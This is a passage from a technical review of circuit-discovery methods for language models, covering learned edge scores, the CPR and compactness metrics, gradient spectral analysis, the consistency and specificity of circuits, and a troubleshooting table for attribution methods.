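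In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues learn the scores by training. Every edge's score starts at zero. Each training step draws a random circuit size, turns the scores into a soft mask of that size, and uses the mask to mix each edge's activation with its corrupted value. It then adjusts the scores so that the model favours the right answer more strongly. After training, the scores give a single ranking of the edges, from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size.

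The learned scores reached an average of 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next method. The leaderboard uses a private test set, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the table. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so scores this high mean the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the whole model does. That is useful for finding components that promote a behaviour, but it's a poor sign if the goal is to describe how the model works.

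Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because values far above 1 at some circuit sizes can offset failures at others, and large circuits dominate the score. They propose compactness, the share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the clean answer above the corrupted one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On compactness, the learned scores were better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others. Training that emphasised small circuits put the learned scores ahead but lowered their CPR somewhat.

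After one step of plain gradient descent, the learned scores equal, on average, those from a form of integrated gradients, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. With further training, each score can adjust to the others, which integrated gradients doesn't allow because its path is fixed.

The comparison also helps show where gradient methods go wrong. When Arora and colleagues ranked whole components, the rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from those based on the learned scores for feedforward blocks, but not for attention heads. Saturated attention is therefore probably not the main reason these methods do badly on the benchmark. However, a head's output comes after its own softmax, so this result doesn't show how well the methods score queries and keys.

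Gradient spectral analysis, a method from *Beyond Patching*, ranks components without corrupted prompts. For each task, Zhang and colleagues take 100 examples and average the gradients over five paraphrases of each. They then apply singular value decomposition within each layer and score each head by its contribution to the main directions.

They tested the ranking by patching in corrupted activations for the top heads and measuring how fast performance fell. On four of the six tasks they plot for GPT-2 Small, the new method beat EAP and both versions of EAP-IG within the top ten heads. On IOI, its ten highest-ranked heads were all among the 26 that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and so were EAP-IG's top ten. Ranking heads by only the size of the gradients, or only how well their directions agreed, worked much worse.

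However, the method leaves out a head's query and key weights when it scores the head. It also computes gradients on unmodified prompts, so saturation in later layers can still hide an earlier head's effect.

### Consistent across prompts or specific to a task

A circuit can do well on the benchmark and still vary from prompt to prompt, or consist of components that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested both possibilities on six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task. They took the top 10% of nodes as the circuit for each prompt. The nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task circuit.

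They measure consistency by reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. The specificity gap is how much more a task's accuracy falls, on average, when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. The table gives the median reuse and the average gap across models and tasks.

| Units | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
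|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feedforward blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Feedforward neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. The pattern holds for both scoring methods, so it probably comes from the size of the units and not from integration. Sparse features were tested only in Gemma-2-2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

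Ablating the neurons for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some components seem to be specialised.

The test's ablation makes components look less specific than they might be. Li and Subramani set activations to zero, and got similar results when they replaced them with averages. Both methods remove everything a feedforward block contributes to a particular prompt, including information that any task would need. Patching in activations from a matched prompt would remove only the information that differs between the two prompts. A circuit could then carry information specific to its task even if other tasks use the same components.

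EAP-IG's node rankings also contained surprisingly few attention heads in some models. Feedforward blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. For studying attention, it is better to rank the heads separately, or to score edges into the heads' queries and keys.

One of Li and Subramani's controls, which is easy to adopt, compares ablating a circuit with ablating a random set of other components of the same size and type. On Boolean logic, the circuit of whole components was highly consistent across prompts, but ablating it did little more damage than ablating the random set. So a component's presence in the circuit on every prompt doesn't show that it matters.

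In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and colleagues found nine components, mostly in the first three layers, that supported all twelve of their tasks, and more specialised heads from layer 7 onwards. They describe two heads as specific to comparing numbers. Keeping only the directions used by these heads raised the preference for the right answer by 0.32 and 0.40 on the two number tasks. But it lowered the preference by 0.50 on IOI, a significant effect that contradicts their statement that the other tasks were unaffected.

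### Symptoms, causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Every sparse feature scores exactly zero | The program differentiates through the subtraction that defines the SAE error | Treat the error as a constant |
| Every EAP score is zero | The loss is KL divergence, which has no gradient on the clean prompt | Use EAP-IG or a task metric |
| A query or key scores near zero, but its attention weights differ greatly between the prompts | Saturated softmax | Patch it, or recompute the softmax as in AtP\* |
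| More steps don't raise the score of a saturated head | The path leaves that head's attention weights fixed | Start the path before the softmax and recompute the weights |
| The scores don't add up to the change in output | Too few steps, or a method without completeness | Check that completeness applies, then double the steps |
| The sum is right, but the ranking changes when the steps double | Errors cancel, often because a head switches between two steps | Add steps and plot the attention weights along the path |
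| A score changes sign with the baseline | The baselines ask different questions | Choose the baseline that fits the question and report both scores |
| A high-scoring item has almost no effect when patched | Cancelling gradients on blended inputs, or a backup component | Patch it together with the likely backup |
| Random subsets reveal a large effect among low-scored items | A false negative | Patch the items with the largest differences and add them to the candidates |
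| The top edges pass individual patching, but the circuit's faithfulness is near zero | A missing connection, often into an early feedforward block | Build the circuit backwards from the logits and check the edges from the embeddings |
| Faithfulness levels off well below 1 | The metric, or inaccurate scores | Try KL divergence, then more steps or another scoring method |
| Faithfulness is well above 1 | The circuit leaves out components that hurt performance | Select edges by absolute score |
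| The circuit is faithful with corrupted activations but not with zeros | It relies on information that both prompts share | Repeat the analysis with a corrupted prompt that changes this information |
| Ablating the circuit harms unrelated tasks just as much | General-purpose components | Compare it with other tasks' circuits, or score neurons or features |
| The circuit differs widely between prompts | Units that are too small, or several mechanisms for one task | Group similar prompts, or score larger units |
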